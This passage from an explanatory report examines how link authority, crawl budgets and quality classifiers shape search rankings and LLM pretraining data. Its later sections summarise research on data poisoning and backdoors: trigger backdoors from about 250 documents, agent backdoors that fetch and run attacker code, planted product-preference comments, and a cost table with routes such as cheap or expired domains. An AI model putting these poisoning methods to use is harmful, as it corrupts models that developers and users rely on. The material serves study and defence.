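Google's countermeasures had little lasting effect on the drug results. After it changed its ranking in February 2011 to demote low-quality pages, the share of redirecting results fell by 2.3 percentage points, but then rose by 15.5 points between April and June. Google then gradually stopped sending websites visitors' search terms, which the simplest redirects relied on, but the share still rose by another 9.9 points.

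Redirects began to decline only in early 2013, after the main browsers had also started to withhold the search terms. Leontiadis and colleagues consider this a plausible cause but do not claim to have proved it. Some attackers had switched to methods that the researchers' software missed, but too few to explain the whole decline of about 20 points. If the browser change was the cause, making visitors harder to sort and sell reduced redirects more than changing the ranking did.

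The median time before a hacked site stopped redirecting or dropped out of the search results fell from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 in late 2013. The number of infected sites grew considerably in the same years, so attackers made up for the faster cleanup by hacking more sites. They may not have needed many, because when Wang, Savage and Voelker infiltrated one influential network of hacked sites in *Juice*, they were surprised to find it modest in size, with few sites joining or leaving. They took this as a sign that defenders were putting little pressure on it.

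### What authority is worth

Paying for authority makes sense when the visitors it brings are worth more than it costs. If a page gets *n* extra visitors a day, each visitor brings in *v* dollars on average, and the page keeps its place for *T* days, then manipulation pays when

$$v \cdot n \cdot T > C$$

where *C* is the cost of getting the page into that place, including whatever the manipulator stands to lose if caught. J.C. Penney had a large legitimate business to lose. An anonymous pharmacy that hides behind other people's websites loses one hacked site and moves to the next.

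The price of a link depends on the scoring formula, which determines what else would have the same effect. In the earlier link-farm example, one link from a high-scoring page was worth about 13,000 farm pages to a spammer. If a farm page costs one cent, no sensible buyer would pay more than 130 dollars for that link. Once a search engine starts from a seed set, farm pages add nothing, so the buyer will pay up to the value of the traffic. A good defence against fake endorsements therefore raises the price of real ones and gives honest sites more reason to sell them.

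Link buyers cannot see the scores that Google uses. Commercial services sell "authority" scores for sites, but Google says these don't correspond to any of its own signals. Link prices based on these scores are therefore only a rough guide to how much a link affects a ranking, and some buyers probably pay for links that have no effect.

Advertising also limits how much a site will spend on manipulation. A dress shop can pay the search engine for each click, so it has no reason to spend more than that per visitor on manipulation. Unlicensed pharmacies don't have this option. Google paid 500 million dollars to settle a US Department of Justice case over their advertisements, as Leontiadis and colleagues recount, and then took steps to keep them out. Manipulation was one of the few ways left for these pharmacies to reach people searching for drugs, which probably helps explain why they dominated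 the results.

A hacked site can draw very few visits. One campaign studied by John and colleagues used more than 5,000 domains and drew more than 81,000 visits, or about 16 per domain. The campaign spread malicious software, and its earnings per visit may have been quite different from those of a campaign selling drugs. But if it had sold Viagra at the 2005 rate of 6 dollars per sale, and one visitor in a hundred had bought some, each domain would have earned about a dollar. At that rate, hacking is profitable only if using software to break into each additional site costs almost nothing.

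The time *T* matters as much as the number of visits. Among 26,673 hacked sites in the drug study, a third stopped redirecting within five days and the median was 19 days, but 17 percent kept redirecting for at least six months. Those long-lived sites alone bring the average above 30 days. Much of the income must therefore have come from sites that nobody was looking after, so faster cleaning by attentive owners does little to reduce it. The traffic brokers are a better target because most of the traffic went through a few of them, and these were mostly on a small number of networks.

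### Renting out a reputation

Third-party content on a reputable site is the hardest of these cases to judge, because the site's owner has agreed to it. A newspaper might let a coupon company run a section of its site in return for a share of the income. The coupon pages then rank higher than they would on the coupon company's own site. Search marketers call this parasite SEO, and Google calls it site reputation abuse.

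Authority that is bought, inherited or borrowed breaks the assumption that a host's standing is evidence about each of its pages. Google says in its rules that it generally presumes individual pages, including new ones, match the overall quality of the other pages on their domain.

Google announced its first rule against the practice in March 2024 and began to enforce it in May. It has changed the rule twice since then, and each time it changed how much the host's own involvement counts:

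| Version | What the rule covers | Does the host's involvement matter? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Third-party pages that exist to manipulate rankings and have little or no oversight from the host | Yes, close involvement takes a page outside the rule |
| November 2024 | Third-party pages that exploit the host's ranking signals | No |
| August 2026 | Third-party content that is on the host mainly because of the host's ranking signals | Yes, reviewers ask whether the host's input makes it fully part of the site |

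Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) explains the first change. After looking at licensing deals, partial ownership and other arrangements, Google concluded that the content remained third-party however much the host was involved. Separately, the announcement says that Google's systems may treat a section that is very different from the rest of a site as its own site, so that it no longer benefits from the main site's reputation. Google said that this was not a penalty.

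The rule has never covered all outside content. It exempts syndicated news, opinion columns, advertising aimed at a publication's regular readers, and sites made for user-generated content, such as forums. Forums could not appear in search without the last exemption, but it leaves open a route for manipulation that matters a great deal for AI assistants.

### The European inquiry

Publishers objected that the rule punished legitimate business. They argued that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are ordinary sources of income for a news organisation, and that a penalty could remove one from search almost overnight (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*). Google started issuing many such penalties to European sites in January 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025).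 The Current, a news site about advertising, reports that the German media company ActMeraki complained in April 2025 that the policy was affecting its revenue. The European Publishers Council also filed a complaint, arguing that the policy hit news publishers disproportionately.

The European Commission opened an inquiry into Google in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts the largest technology platforms. According to CDE Almería's *EU investigates Google for possible DMA breach in demoting media content*, the inquiry concerns whether Google gives publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search results. The Commission had seen signs that Google was demoting news sites because they carried content from commercial partners. Pandu Nayak, the Google engineer whose account of the company's ranking came up earlier, replied that the inquiry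 "risks rewarding bad actors", as Berry reported for the broadcaster DW. The Commission could fine Google up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach, and up to 20 percent for a repeated one.

Google offered changes in the spring of 2026 (The Next Web, 2026) and put new rules into effect on August 30. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) says that penalties under the policy no longer affect search results for people in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site there so that, over time, the section ranks independently. The penalties continue for searchers elsewhere, so the same coupon page can rank lower outside the area than inside it.

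Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, explains that a penalty pushes a page below the place it would otherwise have, while separation removes the advantage it got from its host. Separation seems the better answer to borrowed authority, because a useful coupon section can keep whatever standing it earns for itself, while a casino page that depended on its host loses that support. But separation is slower and less certain than a penalty, because under Google's rules a separated section doesn't immediately lose the main site's ranking signals, and separation isn't automatic even for pages that Google had penalised before.

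The new rules also answer part of the publishers' complaint outside Europe, because the criteria for reviewing a section apply worldwide. Reviewers consider whether the section's design and quality match the rest of the site, whether somebody takes responsibility for the content, and whether identical text appears elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. In one of Google's examples, a coupon section run with a partner is acceptable because the publisher selects the offers, links to them from its articles and handles complaints. In another, a business publication hosts an unsigned article with links to sellers of CBD oil. The article isn't linked from any menu and duplicates a marketplace's text, so Google would probably penalise it outside the EEA.

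A Commission spokesman welcomed the change as a "repeal" of the policy, according to The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). Google described it as an adjustment to how it enforces the policy, which fits the published rules better. ITIF, an American think tank, criticised the change as a cost of the European law in *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026). The Commission said it would monitor how Google applied the new rules. It had aimed to finish the inquiry within 12 months, but that target passed in November 2026, apparently without a formal decision to close the case. Late that month, Google's published rules still treated Europe differently from the rest of the world.

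Neither side has published how pages in these sections rank before and after separation, which would settle the argument. The publishers would be right that readers valued the content itself if most pages kept their places, whereas a drop for most of them would mean their rankings had depended on the host's name.

### Scoring the host or the page

Google's reviewers have to check who wrote a page because the host's score does not identify the author. A search engine could avoid the problem by scoring each page only on its own links, but most pages have too few links for that.

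A compromise is to start from the host's score and let the page's own links gradually replace it:

$$s(p) = \frac{k\,H + n\,e(p)}{k+n}$$

Here *H* is the host's score, *n* is the number of links to the page, *e(p)* is the average score that those links suggest, and *k* is the number of links that the host's reputation counts for. Real ranking systems are more complicated, but any system that combines a host's reputation with links to the page must choose how much weight to give each.

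Suppose the botanical garden's host scores 0.8 and *k* is 10. The garden publishes a warning about a poisonous shrub, and on the same day a company that rents part of the site publishes a page that calls the shrub's berries edible. Neither page has any links yet, so both score 0.8, and changing *k* wouldn't separate them. If the search engine ignores the host, it still has no basis for ranking one page above the other, and the garden's expertise doesn't affect the ranking until other people link to the warning.

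Giving the host less weight also makes bought links more powerful. For example, a page on an obscure host that scores 0.1 might have ten bought links from sites that suggest a score of 0.9. The page scores 0.5 when *k*, the host's weight, is 10, and 0.77 when *k* is 2. Scoring sections separately is a middle course, since the pages in a section can pool their evidence. But someone still has to identify where each section begins, and this method can't isolate a single page that a hacker or a paying partner has placed among the host's own articles.

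## How authority enters pretraining data

Most developers of pretraining datasets start from pages that others have collected. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that ranks hosts by harmonic centrality, publishes a crawl of more than two billion pages about once a month. It cites a Mozilla Foundation study in which at least 64 percent of 47 large language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of its data. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that some leading companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, also run their own crawlers. Openly documented methods are therefore only a partial guide to what these companies do.

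Authority directly affects which pages the crawler fetches and which whole sources the builders include or exclude. It affects selection indirectly when a program compares the remaining pages with text the builders trust.

### Deciding what to fetch

An average monthly crawl contains links to more than 25 billion different addresses, according to *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023), a set of slides by an engineer at the archive. The crawler can fetch only about three billion pages, so it has to choose. It used PageRank until 2012, then relied on lists of addresses donated by the search engine blekko. Since 2017 it has used harmonic centrality, which is high for sites that most of the web can reach in a few links. Common Crawl calculates the scores from three monthly crawls and uses them to choose pages for the next three. Nagel describes harmonic centrality as more robust against link spam than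 PageRank, which fits the earlier calculation that even a million farm pages add little to a harmonic score.

A domain's rank determines how many of its addresses the crawler may take. In 2022 the limit was 35 million for the top domains and 1,000 for domains ranked below 64 millionth or new to the crawler, with a logarithmic scale in between. A top domain can therefore contribute up to 35,000 times as many pages as an obscure one, although each page counts equally in the archive.

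The minimum of 1,000 has the same weakness as PageRank's fixed amount, because anyone can collect it again by registering another domain. In October 2017 the crawler fetched 56 million pages from a cluster of spam sites on 70,000 domains, which was about 800 pages per domain and 1.5 percent of that crawl. Common Crawl responded by limiting the number of subdomains it visits per domain and trying to block the worst clusters.

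To find such clusters, it looks for low-ranking domains with far too many subdomains or outgoing links. Blogspot.com and wordpress.com each had more than five million known subdomains in 2021, but they ranked 24th and 18th, so they were not suspicious by this test. Anyone who starts a blog on either platform shares that platform's large budget.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, checked how much the archive had taken from websites built to feed useless or false text to AI crawlers. They found 564 different documents from three such sites in the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026. One of the sites generates an endless maze of pages, but only 495 of the documents came from it. The counts don't show whether the budget or something else stopped the crawler.

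### Lists of unwanted and trusted sources

After the crawl, dataset builders remove some sites by name. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the filters for Dolma 3, an open training corpus, include blocklists of web addresses.

Other lists specify pages to include. OpenAI built WebText, the training data for its GPT-2 model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. A public successor, OpenWebText2, contains the text of all pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times by April 2020. Upvotes are endorsements, but this rule counts them equally regardless of who casts them. Baack objects that Reddit's users are largely homogeneous and that many of them take part in toxic communities, whose favourite links were probably included too.

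Builders also add whole collections that they consider good, such as Wikipedia or the books of Project Gutenberg. They include these without making them compete with crawled pages for a place, and can give them extra weight by having the model read them several times. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, according to Graf and colleagues, so even five readings would raise its share to only about a third of 1 percent. It can have more influence when a program uses it as the standard for judging other documents.

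According to *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), blocklists and lists based on social-media links are the only signals in production pipelines that come close to using the link graph. Filters that use only the text do most of the remaining selection.

### Classifiers trained on trusted text

*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a widely used open classifier, known as DCLM's. It learns from two sets of documents, one of reference text that the builders consider high quality and one of ordinary pages from a web crawl. In effect, it gives every word and every pair of neighbouring words a weight $w$, which is positive if the word or pair is more typical of the reference text and negative if it is more typical of the crawl. A document that contains $n$ such words and pairs, $x_1$ to $x_n$, gets the score

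$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}, \qquad a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)$$

The score lies between 0 and 1, and builders keep the documents above a threshold. The formula does not use the host, the author or links, so a page scores well if its wording resembles the reference text, regardless of who wrote it or whether it is true.

*GneissWeb* (2025) reports that part of the reference text was a collection of instructions with answers. The rest was high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Reddit votes therefore still influence what enters the training data, but they now select a style of writing instead of a list of sources.

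Builders have a good reason to use such classifiers. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that quality filters improved models on nearly all tasks, even though they left less text to train on. Filtering can also be very strict. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that 2.1 percent of a raw crawl was left after all of DCLM's filters.

Because the filter is so strict, misjudging a page by its form can exclude it. Suppose the botanical garden's warning about the berries is a terse notice, while the page that calls them edible is a thorough explanation for beginners. The classifier may admit only the second page. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that a classifier trained the way DCLM's was may have learned to give lower scores to news articles and other text that isn't in question-and-answer form, however well written it is.

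Zhang and colleagues tested filters on text from Poison Fountain, a service that generates deliberately false text and faulty code for website owners to feed to AI crawlers. Three researchers checked a sample of 158 text documents and found errors in 69.6 percent. DCLM's classifier still scored 42.6 percent of the service's text above its threshold, compared with 11.2 percent of real English pages from a raw crawl.

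The results were different when the text had to pass all the filters that three open training sets use:

| Share of documents that survive | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Raw crawl, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

DCLM's full set of filters removed nearly all of the false text, but also nearly all of the genuine documentation. Most of the false text that the pipelines removed failed a single formatting rule unrelated to the text's errors.

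Some evidence also favours the classifiers. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a different quality classifier rated all the poisoned documents as low quality. The researchers hadn't tried to disguise them, so the result shows that a classifier can catch strange text but leaves open whether one can catch a fluent falsehood.

### Comments that travel with an article

A manipulator doesn't need a whole page. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on somebody else's page would end up in a training set. They did not post anything on real sites. They replaced existing comments in pages from Common Crawl with planted text and ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters:

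$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text extraction keeps the comment}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes the filters}} \approx 0.0013$$

About 0.13 percent of attempts on randomly chosen pages would succeed. This low rate does not by itself protect the data, since poisoning may need only a few hundred documents.

The estimate is probably too high for a manipulator without accounts. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account, which would lower the figure to about 0.03 percent. Moderators or spam filters would also remove some of those comments. But a manipulator would not choose pages at random.

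Planting a comment made little difference to whether a page passed the filters. The pass rate was 7.2 percent for pages with their original comments and 5.5 percent for pages with planted ones. The filters assess the page as a whole, so a comment can pass because the article above it is well written. This is borrowed authority on a smaller scale, since a stranger's comment benefits from the standing of the article rather than that of the host.

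Common Crawl stores pages before their advertisements load, so Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in its pages.

Some developers have a language model rewrite crawled text in the style of an encyclopedia before they train on it. In a test of such rewriting, random characters survived in only 1.2 percent of documents, but planted claims that one company or product was better than a similar one survived in 65.3 percent. The rewriting also gave the surviving claims the style of a trusted source.

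### What centrality is worth without an adversary

Ostendorff, who works at Common Crawl, tested whether the archive's way of choosing hosts finds good training text. Ten classifiers scored each of three million documents from about 530,000 hosts in an early 2024 crawl. Depending on the classifier, differences between hosts accounted for 43 to 62 percent of the variation in scores. Knowing a page's host therefore helps a good deal in predicting its score, but about as much variation remains among pages from the same host.

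Centrality was a poor guide to which hosts had a high share of good pages. If a crawler could fetch only 10 percent of the pages, choosing the most central hosts first would collect 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as choosing hosts at random. An "oracle" selection, based on each host's true share of good pages, would collect 4.0 to 8.0 times as many. Choosing the most central hosts first also roughly halved the number of top-level domains (endings such as .org or .uk) collected.

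Sampling a few pages from each host worked much better. In another simulation, the crawler fetched three pages per host and then concentrated on the hosts whose samples scored best. With a small budget, it collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as a crawler that treated all hosts alike.

"High quality" here means a classifier gave the text a high score, so the comparison can't show whether central hosts are more truthful. A botanical garden's website with terse notices would count as a low-quality host even if the notices were accurate.

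Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, used a more direct test and trained language models on different selections of hosts. They tried several measures of centrality. Betweenness counts how often a host lies on the shortest routes between other hosts, and Katz centrality counts all routes that lead to a host, giving less weight to longer ones. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and averaged the results over 23 tasks:

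| Documents in the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 39.8% |
| Hosts with the highest PageRank | 39.6% |
| Hosts with the highest Katz centrality | 39.2% |
| Hosts with the lowest Katz centrality | 40.5% |
| Equal mix of hosts with high and low betweenness | 41.4% |
| Best scores from DCLM's classifier | 42.3% |
| Equal mix, combined with the classifier | 43.8% |

Combining well-connected and obscure hosts produced a gain, but preferring well-connected hosts did not help, and by one measure the obscure hosts were better. Badoni and colleagues suggest that models learn widely reusable patterns from central hosts and specialised knowledge from peripheral ones. All 18 combinations of centrality and classifier that they tried beat the classifier alone, so the link graph contains useful information that the text lacks.

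The size of the gain is less certain. The 41.4 percent figure comes from the best of several mixtures, and with models of about 400 million parameters, the best mixture beat random selection by only 0.1 points. But the experiment gives builders no reason to favour authoritative hosts to improve performance.

Earlier attempts had also been discouraging. As Ostendorff recounts, the DataComp-LM researchers divided documents into five groups by PageRank and found that none was better than a random sample. In 2025, Yu, Liu and Xiong simulated crawls for their system Craw4LLM. When the crawler fetched the pages with the most incoming links first, the resulting model reached 69.5 percent of the performance that an ideal selection would give. The figure was 78.1 percent for random fetching and 95.3 percent for fetching by classifier score.

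Unlike the work above, CrediBench, a 2025 project by Kondrup and colleagues, aims to predict how credible a source is. It trains a neural network on a 45-million-node part of Common Crawl's link graph. Predicting credibility is closer to what a defender against manipulation needs, since a source can be useful for training without being credible, or credible without being useful.

### The language confound

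Mixing languages accounts for part of centrality's poor performance. Classifiers trained on English misjudge text in other languages, scoring it sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The table shows Ostendorff's median scores for three classifiers and each classifier's correlation with harmonic centrality, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Classifier | Median score, English hosts | Median score, other hosts | Correlation, all hosts | Correlation, English hosts | Correlation, other hosts |
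|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 0.001 | 0.289 | −0.08 | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| Nemotron Quality | 0.49 | 0.37 | +0.17 | +0.13 | +0.01 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.02 |

Mixing languages distorts the correlation between a host's centrality and its classifier score, most clearly with DCLM's classifier. More central hosts score slightly better among English hosts and among non-English hosts, but the correlation is negative when the two groups are combined. This happens if English hosts are more central on average, because DCLM's classifier scores them far lower than other hosts. Nemotron's classifier scores English hosts higher, so combining the groups makes the correlation look stronger than it is within either one.

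A builder who wants only English text removes the other languages anyway, so the correlation within English is more relevant. It is positive for all three classifiers but weak, at most 0.24. Ostendorff cautions that a positive correlation within a language does not prove that centrality would improve a crawl in that language.

### Where a manipulator could intervene

These studies measure how useful the selected text is for training, and none of them lets an adversary respond to the selection rule. *Unsupervised Domain Ranking in Large-Scale Web Crawls*, by Cui, Sparkman and colleagues, comes closest to such a test. It compares ways to set crawl budgets on a web full of spam. Methods based on incoming links and breadth-first search, which explores a graph one step at a time, did better than PageRank and its relatives, including TrustRank. But nobody had designed that spam to defeat those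 methods. No published experiment seems to show whether manipulating a site's centrality can increase its share of a training set, so the likely effects at each step can only be inferred.

Common Crawl (2026) reports on its blog that search marketers track their domains' harmonic centrality and use it to judge which sites to seek links from. A free tool lets them look up about 18 million domains. Unlike Google, Common Crawl publishes its scores, so someone who buys a link can check whether it raised their domain's score.

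A higher rank would mainly help a manipulator with many pages. An obscure domain can already have up to 1,000 addresses in a crawl, which is plenty for one false claim about berries. A manipulator would need a better rank to get hundreds of thousands of pages fetched, and a link from one well-connected site could provide most of the improvement. An expired domain might provide the rank without any new links. Ostendorff found that hosts' ranks barely change in 15 months, so a domain with a new owner could keep its crawl budget for a long time.

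Corrections would also come late. A spam site's old links can influence the budget until Common Crawl calculates new scores. Common Crawl never alters a crawl after publishing it, so a builder who downloads last year's crawl gets the spam it contained, even if the site's owner has since removed it.

Lists of sources have different weak points:

- **Votes.** A rule that requires three votes and ignores who cast them would hardly stop a person with a few accounts. Nobody can vote a new page into a list that closed in 2020, but somebody can take over an address that is already on it.
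- **Blocklists.** A newly registered domain isn't on any list yet. If list-keepers accept reports from the public, a rival could also try to get an honest site listed, much as spam links could once be used for sabotage.
- **Chosen collections.** A manipulator would have to get text into Wikipedia itself and keep it there until somebody makes a copy, which depends on how quickly its editors react.

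Classifiers are probably the easiest point to attack, because a language model can write in almost any style for very little money. Open classifiers also let manipulators score their own text before they publish it. Graf and colleagues simulated this for comments by having a language model revise the planted text over several rounds in response to the filters' results. Revision did not significantly improve the text's survival, probably because a comment is a small part of the page. Somebody who owns the page can change all of its text, so they would gain more from revision.

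A page that says certain berries are edible only has to pass the filters to enter the training data, and a page that warns against eating them can pass too. If both pass, the model trains on both. Neither crawl budgeting nor classification involves comparing the pages' claims.

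## Poisoned documents and the limits of filtering by source

The fourth assumption is that a source with little weight has little influence. If so, a few hundred false pages among billions in a training set should not change the model. Earlier research on poisoning (planting documents in training data to change a model's output) also assumed that a manipulator needs a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

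### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to install a backdoor in a model, however much clean text is in the training data. A backdoor is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular phrase, the trigger. In the main experiment, the model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

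The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. Each model's training data contained about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, to see whether the amount of clean data mattered at a fixed model size. Each combination was run three times, for a total of 72 models.

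The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 when the trigger was present meant noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of all four sizes, while 100 documents did not install the backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

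Souly and colleagues point out that larger models train on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but also need fewer examples to learn something. The extra clean text probably also does little to counteract the poison, because it hardly ever contains the trigger and so gives the model almost no evidence against what it learned from the poisoned documents.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in two smaller experiments. In one, the researchers resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished model, training it further on a small set of chosen examples, so that it obeyed harmful requests only when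 a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, and the threshold for it lies between 100 and 250. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small by today's standards. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so the documents never had to pass a filter. They also did not train the pretrained models further to turn them into assistants.

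### Harder behaviours and later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training. They trained models on 100 billion tokens so that a trigger would make them run a command that fetches and executes a program from an attacker-controlled address. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer, training them first on example answers, then on human preferences, and finally with reinforcement learning on computer tasks.

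The table gives the share of test prompts on which a finished agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. Poisoned text made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining data.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text that occurs in the user's own request | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string planted in something the agent reads | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

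Later training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's rate was 92.0 percent after the first training stage and 92.7 percent after the last. Larger models were more vulnerable, although all three were trained on the same data.

But 0.1 percent was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts, in a single training run. This was a far weaker result than Souly and colleagues got with a tenth as many documents. The two findings are compatible, since this behaviour was harder to teach and had to survive later training, but 250 documents are not enough for everything a manipulator might want.

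Somebody who wants a model to call poisonous berries edible can't rely on a trigger phrase, because people will ask about the berries in their own words. Graf and colleagues tested poisoning without a trigger by training models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included comments favouring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these comments made up 0.001 percent of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. Most of the effect disappeared after fine-tuning on clean conversations, when the figures were 53.6 and 51.3 percent.

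Here the larger models lost more of the effect during fine-tuning, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. The results may differ because the poisoned behaviours differ. Clean conversations train a model to answer ordinary questions, which could weaken a general preference, but they never contain a backdoor's trigger.

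With 0.001 percent of the training data poisoned, the smallest model's preference shifted by 3.0 percentage points before fine-tuning and the largest model's by 11.2. The largest model was trained on 20 times as much text, and therefore on 20 times as many planted comments. This fits the idea that the number of planted comments matters more than their share of the data, although the models also differed in size.

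Medical falsehoods can also affect a model when they make up a tiny share of its training data. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that this took about 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8 percent. The team had generated 150,000 such articles with AI in 24 hours, so writing them took little effort. The poisoned models still did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, according to Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

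The Pile, the training set in that study, includes medical literature from PubMed as well as text from the open web. Including vetted literature doesn't keep unvetted medical claims out of the rest of the data. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon on the team, told his institution, NYU Langone, that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data".

General damage to a model follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text:

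$$\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Each $P$ is a model's perplexity on the same clean text, and $C$ and $a$ are positive numbers that depend on the model's size and training time. The damage depends on the poisoned share of the training set, so a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge set would hardly affect general quality, and a developer who checks only that would be unlikely to notice them. Hu and colleagues' largest models scored 58.5 percent on general benchmarks with the poison and 58.3 percent without it.

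### Poison does not have to outrank anything

In search, a manipulator's page has to outrank the other pages that match the query, so every additional well-endorsed page about shrubs makes the task harder. The backdoor documents did not have to outrank anything, and 20 times as much clean text did not raise the number needed. A larger training set also draws on more websites, so a manipulator has more places to plant the same 250 documents.

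In search, the closest equivalent to a backdoor trigger is a query with terms so rare that only the manipulator's pages match it.

A false claim about a well-covered subject has some competition, because the model also trains on pages that contradict it. None of these experiments varied the number of correct pages, so it is unknown how many pages calling the berries edible would outweigh a thousand warnings, or whether the threshold would be closer to a fixed number or a fixed proportion.

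### What a filter adds to the cost

If producing a behaviour takes $n$ poisoned pages and a filter keeps a share $p$ of those a manipulator places, the manipulator has to place about $n/p$ pages. The table gives this number for $n$ = 250, taking $p$ from the survival rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for Poison Fountain's false text and that Graf and colleagues measured for comments.

| Filter | Share kept | Pages to place |
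|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 250 |
| C4, false text | 50.8% | 490 |
| FineWeb, false text | 13.0% | 1,900 |
| One manipulated page in a hundred gets through | 1% | 25,000 |
| Dolma 3, comments on random pages | 0.13% | 190,000 |
| DCLM, false text | 0.1% | 250,000 |
| The host is excluded | 0% | No number is enough |

Zhang and colleagues found a small real example of this arithmetic. One monthly crawl held 34 pages from the endless-maze website mentioned earlier. In the researchers' reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline, 3.0 percent of such pages survived, so about one should have reached the released dataset, and they found one there.

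*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that DCLM's full pipeline keeps only about 2 percent of a raw crawl, so a filter that keeps one page in a hundred is realistic. With such a filter, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to publish about 25,000, and even then would have only about an even chance of getting 250 through. Publishing about 28,000 would raise that chance to 96 percent, if the filter judges each page independently.

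A hundredfold increase in the number of pages an attacker needs is weak protection because web pages are cheap. Common Crawl budgets 1,000 addresses for an obscure domain, so a single domain could hold all 250 pages. At 800 pages per domain, 25,000 pages would need about 30 domains, which would probably cost a few hundred dollars. A filter facing 25,000 planted pages has to catch more than 99 percent of them to let through fewer than 250. Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that filters would need to catch almost every poisoned document.

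Giving obscure sources less weight has a similar effect. A builder who includes their pages at a hundredth of the usual rate also raises the requirement to 25,000. Both calculations assume that the manipulator's pages do no better than average. A manipulator who tests pages on an open filter before publishing them could beat the average. Zhang and colleagues also ran documents from published poisoning attacks through several pipelines, and the poisoned documents survived about as often as comparable clean ones.

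Excluding a host blocks every page on it but has no effect on pages elsewhere. The manipulator cares about the cost per surviving page, which is $c/p$ if a page costs $c$ to place and survives with probability $p$. On a new domain where a page costs one cent and one in a hundred survives, that comes to a dollar. On a trusted host where half the pages survive, the manipulator could spend 50 cents on each page and still pay a dollar per surviving page. If the builder excludes all new domains, only the trusted host is left, and the manipulator's total cost depends on how hard it is to get 250 pages onto it.

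### Reaching sources that builders already trust

An attacker can take over a trusted host by buying its domain after it expires. The buyer inherits the domain's old links and may also be able to change the contents of an existing dataset. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each user downloads the images later and gets whatever the domain's current owner provides.

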